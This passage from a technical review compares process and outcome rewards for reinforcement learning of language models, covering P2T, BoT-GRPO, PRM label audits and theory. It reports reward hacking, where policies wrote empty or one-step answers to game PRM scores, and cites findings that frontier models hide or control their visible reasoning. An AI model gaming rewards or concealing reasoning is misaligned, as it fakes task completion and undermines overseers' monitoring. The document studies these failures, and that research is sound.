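2. For each token in the step, P2T estimates how much R would change if a neutral token took its place. The neutral token is the PRM's padding token, which almost never appears inside an answer. The token's influence I is the actual score minus the score after the replacement.
3. P2T takes the size of each influence, ignoring its sign, and divides it by the total for the step. The resulting weights w add up to 1.
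4. The token's reward is R + η · w · R, where η sets the strength of the weighting and is normally 0.5.
5. The method adds this reward to the token's GRPO advantage.

Replacing each token in turn would require running the PRM once per token. P2T uses an approximation instead. The PRM represents each token as a vector e, and the gradient of R shows how the score responds to small changes in that vector. If e₀ is the vector of the neutral token, then

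I ≈ ∇R · (e − e₀)

One backward pass through the PRM gives the gradient of one score for all tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues say that P2T needs only one forward and one backward pass. However, each step has its own score, so keeping the scores separate for a ten-step answer would take ten backward passes, which is still far fewer than one per token. The approximation is also most reliable for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change. The researchers accept that the influences are noisy, so every token keeps the full step score as a base.

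If a bad step of five tokens has a score of −0.6, a token with a weight of 0.4 gets a reward of −0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.72. The other four tokens, with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, get −0.69, −0.66, −0.63 and −0.60.

This weighting changes the total, although the researchers describe it as redistributing the step score. The five tokens total −3.0 before weighting and −3.3 afterwards. For a step of n tokens, the total is (n + η) · R, so it still grows with length. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter rule for the turns of an agent. Its weights are positive and average 1, so the three turns of an attempt with an advantage of −1 might get −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8. The average stays at −1 and no turn changes sign.

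Ignoring the sign of the influence can also give a token that lowered the score a larger reward than one that raised it. Suppose a good step scores +0.8 and four of its tokens have influences of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and 0. The second token lowered the score, but its weight of 0.33 gives it a reward of 0.93, more than the 0.87 for the third token, which raised the score. Likewise, in a bad step, a token that raised the score gets an extra penalty.

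Wu, Tan and colleagues also tried a signed version, which would give the second token 0.67, but it did worse than the unsigned one. They suggest that positive and negative influences are unbalanced within a step. Another possibility is that the size of the influence mainly identifies tokens that affect the PRM's score, such as numbers and operators, and that training benefits from weighting those tokens more heavily even when the step as a whole determines the direction of the update.

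Even exact influences would explain only the PRM's score, not the policy's chance of success. Zhang warns that scores from PRMs and judges are only proxies for credit until researchers check them against real continuations or interventions. Zhang adds that the result depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. In the train solution, the useful comparison for "multiply" is with "divide", which the policy might have written instead. P2T compares it with a padding token, which the policy would almost never write.

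### P2T's ablations

Wu, Tan and colleagues tested the parts of P2T on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 48.0% |
| Outcome and step score, equal for all tokens in a step | 50.6% |
| Outcome and P2T | 53.8% |
| P2T with signed influences | 52.6% |
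| P2T with the second-best PRM | 52.4% |
| P2T with the weakest PRM | 50.0% |
| P2T with an end-of-response marker as the neutral token | 50.3% |

Step scores added 2.6 points, and weighting tokens within steps added another 3.2, more than half of the total improvement. This is direct evidence that a step score can be more useful when it is divided unevenly among the step's tokens.

But the gain from weighting is surprisingly large given how little it changes the rewards. The average weight in a step of n tokens is 1/n, so in a 100-token step the average token's reward changes by only 0.5%. A few tokens with large weights could still matter. In distillation experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, training on one well-chosen token per answer was enough, but the other tokens received no training signal, whereas under P2T they keep the full step score.

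The effect also barely depends on the strength of the weighting. Raising η from 0 to 0.25 added 2.9 points, and accuracy then stayed between 53.2% and 53.8% as η rose to 1. Since four settings gave such similar results, P2T's score probably isn't due to a lucky run. However, the gain is measured against a single figure, 50.6% for equal credit within steps, and if that run was unlucky, the real gain from weighting is smaller.

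The choice of PRM matters as much as the weighting. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 53.8% across the three PRMs, and P2T with the weakest PRM did slightly worse than equal credit with the best one. Using an end-of-response marker instead of the padding token as the neutral token removed the entire gain from weighting. The researchers think the marker affects the PRM's judgement because the marker is closely tied to the completion of an answer. If so, the influences depend on both the content of the original token and how the PRM reacts to the replacement.

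Some tasks may not have suitable step scores to convert. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a broad search for process rewards in linear algebra and logical inference. The researchers split reasoning at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and took rewards from a judge model, rules for checking intermediate values, and measures of uncertainty. None of these gave a useful training signal at any of the three model sizes tested. Rewards that seemed plausible for one task didn't suit the other.

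### P2T against outcome and token rewards

Wu, Tan and colleagues compared P2T with outcome rewards on several other models, again averaging scores across seven mathematics tests. They tested Qwen3-1.7B with and without its extended thinking mode.

| Model | Before | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8% | 26.4% | 35.8% |
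| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 63.3% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not thinking | 40.0% | 47.8% | 53.0% |

P2T also raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model from 54.9% to 57.5%. It beat GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and test, but these results come from only five models, so they aren't independent.

In a separate comparison, the researchers trained Eurus-2-7B-SFT, the model that PRIME and SPRO had used, and averaged six tests of mathematics and coding.

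| Method | Source of the extra feedback | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 33.5% |
| PRIME | A reward model trained on final answers | 36.0% |
| SPRO | The policy's own probabilities | 38.4% |
| GRPO with P2T | A PRM trained to judge steps | 40.7% |

The first three methods came in the same order when Wu, Liang and colleagues trained this model in their SPRO study.

P2T scores 2.3 points higher than SPRO, but this doesn't show that P2T assigns credit to tokens more accurately. Only P2T uses a PRM trained on judgements of steps. In the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding those judgements improved the score by 2.6 points even when tokens received equal credit. The table doesn't include a result for the same PRM with equal credit, so the additional information in the PRM could account for the whole lead.

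The same question arises with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model already trained by reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Further training on the same problems with P2T added 6.8 points on the 2024 AIME and 12.1 on MinervaMath, a set of university-level science problems. Wu, Tan and colleagues largely attribute these gains to finer credit assignment, since the training data were not new. But P2T also added the PRM's judgements, which may have supplied knowledge that the small model lacked.

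### Model sizes, seeds and compute

All of the policies in these experiments had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the gains for larger models are uncertain. Scores on small mathematics tests are also noisy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models repeatedly and found that accuracy typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points (one standard deviation) between random seeds. The variation was largest on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, and the 2023 AMC, another American competition, which has 40. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs.

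Wu, Tan and colleagues sampled eight answers per test problem, which should reduce that noise to about 2 to 5 points. The 11.5-point gain over GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME therefore probably reflects a real difference between the two trained models, and averages over seven tests are more reliable still. However, averaging over answers doesn't remove differences between training runs, and the researchers report no repeated runs with different training seeds. Smaller gaps, such as the 1.2 points between signed and unsigned influences, therefore remain uncertain.

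The result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is the one that most needs replicating. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning, and found that most of the gains were within the range of noise. GRPO's 1.6-point gain in the P2T study is consistent with that finding, but P2T's 8.4-point gain over the starting model would be a clear exception.

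P2T reached GRPO's best accuracy on the 2025 AIME in three to four times fewer training steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The reduction in computation must be smaller, because each P2T step also runs a 7-billion-parameter PRM forwards and backwards over every answer. By the usual rule for counting operations, this takes at least three times as much arithmetic as the policy's own update, although both methods also need a lot of computation to generate the answers. The study reports no training times. Wu, Liang and colleagues did measure processor time for SPRO, which needs no extra model and reached GRPO's accuracy in 29% of the time GRPO took.

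### Combining answers of different lengths

A GRPO-style method has to compare token rewards across a group of answers, wherever those rewards come from. The simplest way is to pool all the tokens, subtract their mean reward and divide by the standard deviation, but long answers then affect the mean more than short ones. Suppose a right answer has 10 tokens with a reward of 1 each, and a wrong answer has 90 tokens with a reward of 0 each. The pooled mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each token gets +3 in the right answer and −0.33 in the wrong one.

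*BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by 1 divided by the length of its answer. With these weights, the mean and standard deviation in the example both become 0.5, and the tokens get +1 and −1. The Amazon researchers say this also corrects a length bias in GRPO. But if every token has only the outcome reward, their formulas reduce exactly to the version of GRPO they use for comparison. The weighting therefore prevents a bias that pooling would introduce but doesn't remove one that GRPO already had.

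For mathematics, BoT-GRPO gives every token in a step the same credit. A language model marks each step as right (+1), wrong (−1) or uncertain (0), and every step after the first wrong one gets 0. Each token's reward combines 3 points for a right final answer, a bonus or penalty for formatting, and its step's mark multiplied by 0.5 and divided by the number of steps. In the train solution, the marks would add 0.17 to the reward for each token in step 1 and subtract 0.17 from the reward for each token in step 2.

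Yang, Xiao and colleagues argue that the outcome reward outweighs small step marks, so a wrong mark can't do much harm. This holds when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When every answer is wrong and formatted the same way, only the step marks differ, and dividing by their standard deviation turns those small differences into full-sized advantages. The policy can then learn from problems where ordinary GRPO provides no signal, but what it learns from them depends entirely on the judge.

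With Qwen2.5-3B, BoT-GRPO solved 9.6% of held-out AIME problems on the first attempt, compared with 6.6% for GRPO, and needed about half as many training steps. With four attempts per problem, BoT-GRPO solved 20.6% and GRPO 15.1%. The improvement depended on setting the scores of all steps after an error to 0. The policy hardly improved when the judge marked every step independently or took its own earlier marks into account.

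BoT-GRPO also learned to write web components faster than GRPO, reaching an 80% compilation success rate up to 1.9 times faster. In this task, a compiler can identify the faulty lines. A line with an error receives the full penalty, and lines one, two and three away receive 75%, 50% and 25% of it. This feedback is more detailed than a single score for the whole program, and the part from the compiler is based on an exact check.

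Most of these results come from a single training run on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. First-attempt accuracy on AIME problems ranged from 8.3% to 10.4% depending on the weight given to the step marks. Yang, Xiao and colleagues treat that range as ordinary variation, so the 3-point lead over GRPO isn't large by comparison. They also acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of the length weighting from that of the step marks, since plain GRPO used neither.

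## How label errors and reward exploitation affect each kind of reward

An error in a step score affects every token in the step, however the training method divides the score among them. Changing only the process reward model (PRM) changed P2T's average accuracy by almost four points. Some errors come from the labels used to train the PRM. Others appear during policy training, when the policy finds text that scores well without solving the problem.

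### What experts can agree on

ProcessBench, the usual test of whether a PRM can find mistakes, required a large labelling effort of its own. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Some models put a blank line after nearly every sentence and others wrote long paragraphs, so a language model first divided the solutions into steps of similar scope. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the first wrong step. They hesitated so much over the harder problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions, which PRM800K's graders did not have.

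Three annotators checked each solution considered for ProcessBench. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded the solutions that never got three matching verdicts, about 30% of the total. Among the 3,400 that remained, the first three annotators agreed on only 59% of the flawed MATH solutions and 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, compared with 92% and 80% of the solutions without errors. The position of the first wrong step is therefore less clear on hard problems than advocates of step labels suggest. Because ProcessBench leaves out the solutions that people found hardest to label, a PRM's score on it probably overstates the model's accuracy on ordinary solutions.

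Outcome labels have a different weakness: they reward wrong steps when the final answer is right. Among solutions with right answers, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, so the problem grew with difficulty. The solutions came from 2024 models, and the rates for current ones may differ.

### Rollout labels and consensus filtering

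Many of the same researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, then compared sources of step labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on each (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). The last column gives average accuracy on seven tests when the PRM chose among eight solutions.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench, GSM8K | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | ProcessBench, average | Best of 8 |
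|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two middle rows use the same solutions, so the 6.4-point difference on ProcessBench must come from the labels. Human labels did best on average with the least data, although PRM800K's solutions also differ. Rollout labels worked well only on GSM8K, where the completer seldom fails from a correct step. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts found the first error in 12% of flawed solutions and accepted only 54% of the correct ones. Math-Shepherd's 86% agreement with human judgement was measured on grade-school problems, so it may not hold for harder ones. *Learning Process Rewards via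 Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low ProcessBench score for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, and the best PRM in its comparison used large-scale step annotation.

Best-of-8 selection gives nearly the opposite ranking, and none of the four PRMs beat majority voting (66.2%). This test counts only final answers, so rejecting a right answer with faulty reasoning doesn't improve a PRM's result. Some PRMs seem to have learned to judge mainly the final answer. For four open PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. Two of the four were implicit PRMs, which learn from final answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error 3.8% of the time, the two implicit PRMs 23.5% and 27.4%, and the one trained on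 PRM800K 38.2%.

The Qwen team's remedy is consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if rollouts and a language model judge place the first error at the same step. The hard labels place the first error in the train solution at step 3, but a competent judge would place it at step 2, so the filter would discard the solution.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on those solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the rollout labels. The filter can't remove mistakes that both sources make, and it probably discards hard problems more often than easy ones. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter PRM that the team released after filtering a larger collection scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points more than the PRM800K version.

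Requiring more than one of eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct made the PRM worse, and each further increase in the threshold made it worse again. A stricter threshold catches more mistakes like the multiplication, but it also marks correct steps as wrong on problems where the completer rarely succeeds, and the second effect was evidently larger.

### Audits of step labels

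Two audits from 2026 show how much label quality depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trains models that answer questions by searching documents. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, labelled every step as good or bad, and Claude Opus 4.7 then relabelled 500 of them under the same rules. The two models agreed on 80.6% of those 500 steps.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

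κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. QwQ marked 274 steps as good and Claude 255, so two unrelated labellers with those habits would agree about 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.806 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.61. The average hides large differences:

| Kind of step | Steps | Agreement | Kappa |
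|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

QwQ's labelling prompt included the right answer, which makes answer steps easy to grade. A reasoning step is graded on whether it adds useful information, which is a vaguer criterion. With only 50 reasoning steps, a kappa of 0.12 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though clearly below 0.82. The disagreement does little harm in PRO-Step, where reasoning steps make up 0.5% of the training labels. It is more worrying for mathematics, where almost every step is a reasoning step, although correctness is easier to judge there than usefulness.

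These figures compare one language model with another, not with a person. Kim and colleagues separately graded 50 attempts by hand and agreed with QwQ on 84% of the steps, but they did not break that figure down by kind of step.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is most informative when errors are rare. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 to judge more than 60,000 steps from solutions to AIME problems. The judges agreed on 88.1% of the steps, but GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% as wrong and Claude only 10.1%. At those rates, chance would produce 74.6% agreement, so kappa is about 0.53. Claude accepted more than half of the steps that GPT-5-mini rejected. A policy trained with GPT-5-mini as its judge would therefore receive almost twice as many penalties as one trained with Claude.

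*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write software tests in three steps: analysing a bug, designing an input that triggers it, and predicting the correct output. The researchers checked 450 machine-made step labels by hand and corrected 46 (10.2%). They may have missed some errors because they reviewed existing labels instead of grading from scratch. If errors at that rate were independent, 72% of three-step solutions would have all their labels right, but only 34% of ten-step solutions would. A process reward model (PRM) adds its own errors, and the one trained for this task disagreed with the corrected labels 22.9% of the time.

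### Indirect checks on token rewards

A comparable human audit of single tokens is impractical. A typical DeepSeek-R1 answer to an AIME problem has 23,000 tokens, so 450 judgements would cover 2% of one answer. It is also unclear what to ask the annotators, since a token's effect on the chance of success depends on how often this particular policy would have recovered from a mistake.

Researchers therefore check token rewards indirectly. They can add up the rewards within each step and test the totals on ProcessBench, where IPVRM reached at most 45.6. This tests whether the step scores are sensible, but not whether the right tokens are rewarded. They can also sample continuations after alternative tokens, as Armandpour and colleagues did, but this takes a lot of compute. The check that takes the least compute is to compare training runs, for example one that rewards chosen tokens and one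 that rewards random tokens. A gain over the random version shows that the choice of tokens helps, but not that each reward is accurate.

### Padding and potential-based rewards

Accurate labels don't prevent exploitation if the training method combines the step scores badly. Suppose a process reward model gives every correct step 0.9 and training maximizes the sum. A solution with three real steps scores 2.7. Ten trivial steps, such as restatements of the question, score 9.0 without solving anything, even though each is labeled correctly.

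Averaging step scores removes the reward for length but lets padding dilute a mistake. Three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.63, and adding ten trivial steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.84.

Rewarding each step by the change in the prefix's value avoids both problems. If the policy starts with a 50% chance of success and reaches the right answer, the rewards add up to +0.5 regardless of the number of steps. A restatement that leaves the chance of success unchanged earns zero, as does a detour, in total, if it lowers the chance and then restores it.

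The reward-shaping theorem that Cui and colleagues cite for PRIME comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Their method adds an extra reward each time the policy moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ is any fixed function of the state, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if Φ has the same value, normally zero, for every finished answer. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel as in the train table, so the extra rewards for a whole answer add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). Every answer to a problem starts from the same state, so if Φ(end) is also the same, every answer gains the same constant and their order doesn't change.

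The potential doesn't have to be accurate at intermediate steps, as long as it is the same for every finished answer. If it overrates one step by 0.3, the answer gains 0.3 there and loses it later. But a learned value model, like PRIME's reward model, usually gives different scores to different finished answers, which breaks this condition. Suppose both answers start at 0.5, and the model gives a correct but unusual solution 0.6 at its end and a persuasive wrong one 0.95. The differences alone then add up to 0.1 for the correct answer and 0.45 for the wrong one. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for the correct answer raises its total to 1.1, above the wrong answer's 0.45. But if the differences count three times as much, the wrong answer scores higher again, 1.35 to 1.30.

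Setting the potential to zero at the end of every answer restores the guarantee that the added reward doesn't change which policy is best. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy, and a bad potential can misdirect training for a long time. It also doesn't cover methods that credit each step with only its own change in potential, or that rescale rewards within a group of answers.

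### PURE and the lowest step score

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURE, a method that scores a solution by its weakest step. It weights each step score r in proportion to exp(−r / T), so low scores dominate. With T = 0.1 and scores of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.6 for the train solution, the wrong multiplication gets 99% of the weight and the total is 0.104. Adding ten trivial steps that each score 0.9 would raise the total only to 0.106.

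An experiment by Gan and colleagues suggests that the lowest step score is a sensible choice of score for a whole answer. They combined the same PRM's step scores into one score per answer in four ways and added it to the outcome reward. The share of fully successful tests was 26.8% with the minimum, 25.9% with the product, 24.7% with the mean and 23.8% with the last score, compared with 25.2% for outcome rewards alone. Using a separate score for each step gave 27.7%. With only 437 test tasks, neighbouring results differ by a few tasks, so the exact order is uncertain.

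The best rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores mean. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the minimum and the product suited PRMs trained on correctness labels, while the last score worked better for PRMs trained on rollouts. A rollout score already estimates the chance that the rest of the solution will succeed. If that estimate is 80% at each of ten steps, multiplying the scores gives 0.11 because it counts the same risk ten times.

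Using the minimum step score as the reward removes the reward for padding but creates an incentive to write less, because each additional step could receive a low score. A policy that writes one safe step and stops can outscore one that finishes the problem but includes one doubtful step.

### What happened in training

Policies in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* learned to exploit PURE in this way. The paper trains a PRM without human labels or known answers. A language model reads a series of solutions with a plus or minus after each step, and the PRM learns to place the first minus in a solution so that the language model assigns the highest probability to the marks across the whole series. For comparison, the paper also trains a PRM of the same design on PRM800K's human labels. It then uses PURE to train three policies with each PRM, running each combination three times.

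| Policy | PRM with human labels | PRM without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 updates | No collapse in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred updates | No collapse in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed after about 30 updates | Collapsed after about 100 updates |

With the human-labelled PRM, the policies eventually wrote empty or nearly empty answers, such as a line break, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, the one policy that collapsed wrote a single correct step and stopped. When asked to solve an equation, for example, it explained only how to clear the denominators and scored 0.98. Adding an answer check on 10% of the problems didn't prevent the collapses, and one policy collapsed sooner.

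The researchers then trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised training on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The empty answers disappeared, but the policy learned to write its entire solution as one long step. This suggests that the labels, more than the training procedure, determine which weakness a policy exploits. It also shows the risk of letting a policy choose its own step boundaries, since fixed-length segments would have prevented the one-step solutions.

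Where training stayed stable, the results were good. The smaller mathematics model averaged 47.3% on three tests with the unsupervised PRM, compared with 43.2% with outcome rewards. Yet the unsupervised PRM is worse than the best supervised PRMs on ProcessBench, which measures how accurately a PRM finds errors in ordinary solutions. So this accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a PRM withstands optimization.

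Gan and colleagues saw a similar failure when they rewarded step scores on every answer. The policy kept the required headings but left most of the sections empty. Full success fell to 23.3%, below the 25.2% for outcome rewards alone, though the difference is only eight tasks. When they counted step scores only for answers that had already passed both checks, success rose to 27.7%. Under this rule, an empty answer earns nothing from the PRM, but correct steps in failed answers also get no credit of their own, so the method loses one of the main advantages claimed for step labels.

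DeepSeek abandoned PRMs in *DeepSeek-R1* partly because of reward hacking. Retraining the PRM to keep up with the policy would also have taken more computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding a search, but judged that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation. The two stable mathematics policies show that exploitation isn't inevitable within a few hundred updates, but those runs were far smaller than DeepSeek's.

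A policy can also score its own steps. In Stepwise Think-Critique, one model writes a short critique and a score of 1 or 0 after each of its reasoning steps. When Xu, Lan and colleagues added these scores to the reward, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose by 1.2 points with one attempt per problem but fell by 0.5 points with eight. They concluded that the gain wasn't robust. The result comes from one training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its critiques missed 43% of the steps that GPT-5-mini considered wrong, so a more accurate critic might do better.

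Training on stored preference pairs leaves less room for reward exploitation because the judge doesn't score the policy's new outputs. The judge's mistakes remain in the data, but training can't exploit new ones. PRO-Step adds its PRM's score to a tree search, then trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. It keeps a pair only if the better branch also led to clearly better final answers, which limits the effect of a wrong PRM score. With a PRM weight of 0.3, an average of 34.5% of answers were exactly right across five tests, compared with 32.7% without the PRM. Weights of 0.5 and 1 gave 31.4% and 33.4%, and this uneven pattern suggests that part of the gain is noise.

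### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Even a perfect step label applies only to the written solution. If the model works out the answer internally and then writes a plausible derivation, a grader can confirm that the derivation is valid but not that the model used it to reach the answer. Step rewards may then improve the written derivation without changing how the model solves the problem.

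This limit matters more as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that frontier models solve a growing share of hard problems with no visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A program that checks the final answer still works equally well, but a PRM has fewer steps to score, and those steps may reveal less about how the model reached its answer.

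## Whether step labels add information that final answers lack

Step labels cost more than answer checks, so their value depends on whether they add information that a large enough set of final answers lacks. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. At DeepMind, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. The trace error is the share of right answers that contain at least one wrong step, which human raters estimated from 200 right answers per model.

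One version of the model was given five worked examples, generated its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. Another trained to imitate solutions written by people. At test time, each generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
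| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

The first two versions were almost equally accurate, but the one trained on final answers made reasoning errors in more of its correct answers. In one solution it wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still got the right total. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Each range runs from the errors both raters found to the errors at least one found.

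This comparison doesn't test step labels, because the human solutions are demonstrations, which show the model what to write next. A step label only judges what the model has already written. Demonstrations can be very efficient. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a simplified class of models, the number of demonstrated solutions needed doesn't grow with their length, but the proof doesn't cover correctness labels.

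The last two rows do test step labels, and the differences are small. The outcome reward model seems to have learned much of what the step labels contained. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Their PRM was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, so its results may understate what step labels can add.

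### When outcomes are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied the question mathematically. In their setting, every step has a true reward, and an existing policy has written a fixed set of solutions. A dataset with step labels records each reward, while one with outcome labels records only the total. They propose fitting a step-reward function whose totals match the outcome labels, then using it to fill in the missing step rewards. With high probability, the error in the estimated average reward of a new policy is at most about

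H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R| / δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled solutions, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The formula leaves out a constant factor.

C measures coverage, or how well the old solutions represent what the new policy does. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and either algebra or arithmetic gives the same intermediate result at each one. The old policy chooses each method half the time, and the new one always chooses algebra. At any single step, the new policy uses algebra twice as often as the old one, so C is 2. But the old policy writes an all-algebra solution only once in 1,024 attempts, so the ratio for whole solutions is 1,024. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the single-step ratio is enough for learning from outcomes, which researchers had generally assumed depends on the whole-solution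 ratio.

The fitted rewards could have the right totals but the wrong parts, such as an error of +0.3 at one step and −0.3 at another. Suppose that openings P and Q reach the same intermediate result, and that endings X and Y both continue from it. If the fitted totals are right for PX, PY and QX, then X and Y must have the same error, and so must P and Q. The total for QY is therefore also right, even if no one has written that solution. Intermediate results where this reasoning fails must be rare in the old data, and they can be at most C times as common under the new policy as they are in that data. Adding up the possible failures over all steps gives the polynomial factor in H.

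The individual step rewards may still be wrong, because errors that always cancel out don't change any total. The theorem lets developers compare policies, but it doesn't guarantee that they can tell from outcomes which step contains a mistake.

The theorem also fits language models poorly, because the state includes all the text so far and two solutions seldom return to the same state. If the text of the ten-step problem shows which method each step used, the final state identifies the whole solution and C rises from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single tokens essentially reduces to coverage of whole answers. The theorem is useful for language models only if they can treat texts with the same content but different wording as equivalent.

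### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantages of any policy μ, which rollouts can estimate, can serve as step rewards. If we sum μ's advantages across the steps of each solution another policy writes, the average total equals that policy's success rate minus μ's. The policy with the highest average total is therefore the one that succeeds most often, even if μ is a poor policy.

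Rewarding each step by μ's chance of success doesn't have this property. Suppose a problem can be attempted with a careful method or a shortcut, and μ chooses each half the time. The careful method always works if the second step is done properly, but μ does that only 10% of the time. The shortcut works 60% of the time whatever the second step is.

| | Careful method, done properly | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
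| True chance of success | 1 | 0.6 |
| μ's chance of success after each step | 0.1, then 1 | 0.6, then 0.6 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| μ's advantage at each step | −0.25, then +0.9 | +0.25, then 0 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Adding up the chances of success favours the shortcut, while adding up the advantages favours the careful method by the correct margin of 0.4.

The theorem shows that useful step rewards can come entirely from final answers, which may be why adding Math-Shepherd's rollout labels to an implicit PRM brought no improvement. But estimated advantages contain errors, and under the theorem, the harm from those errors can grow with the number of steps. The theorem also doesn't show how quickly training will find the best policy.

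These results don't cover a policy that has to collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that outcomes can be enough in this case too, given good coverage. But they also construct a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, it grows only with the square of the number of features. They also show that fitting a reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because the policy may never collect the data that would correct the model.

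### Signals that fade with distance

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses how much a final outcome reveals about one earlier step. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track after each step, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. A solution that is on track 20 steps before the end is then only 12 percentage points more likely to finish on track than one that is off track, because each step shrinks the difference in probability by a tenth (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

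Detecting a smaller difference takes more data. To tell from outcomes whether step t was valid, the number of solutions must be at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

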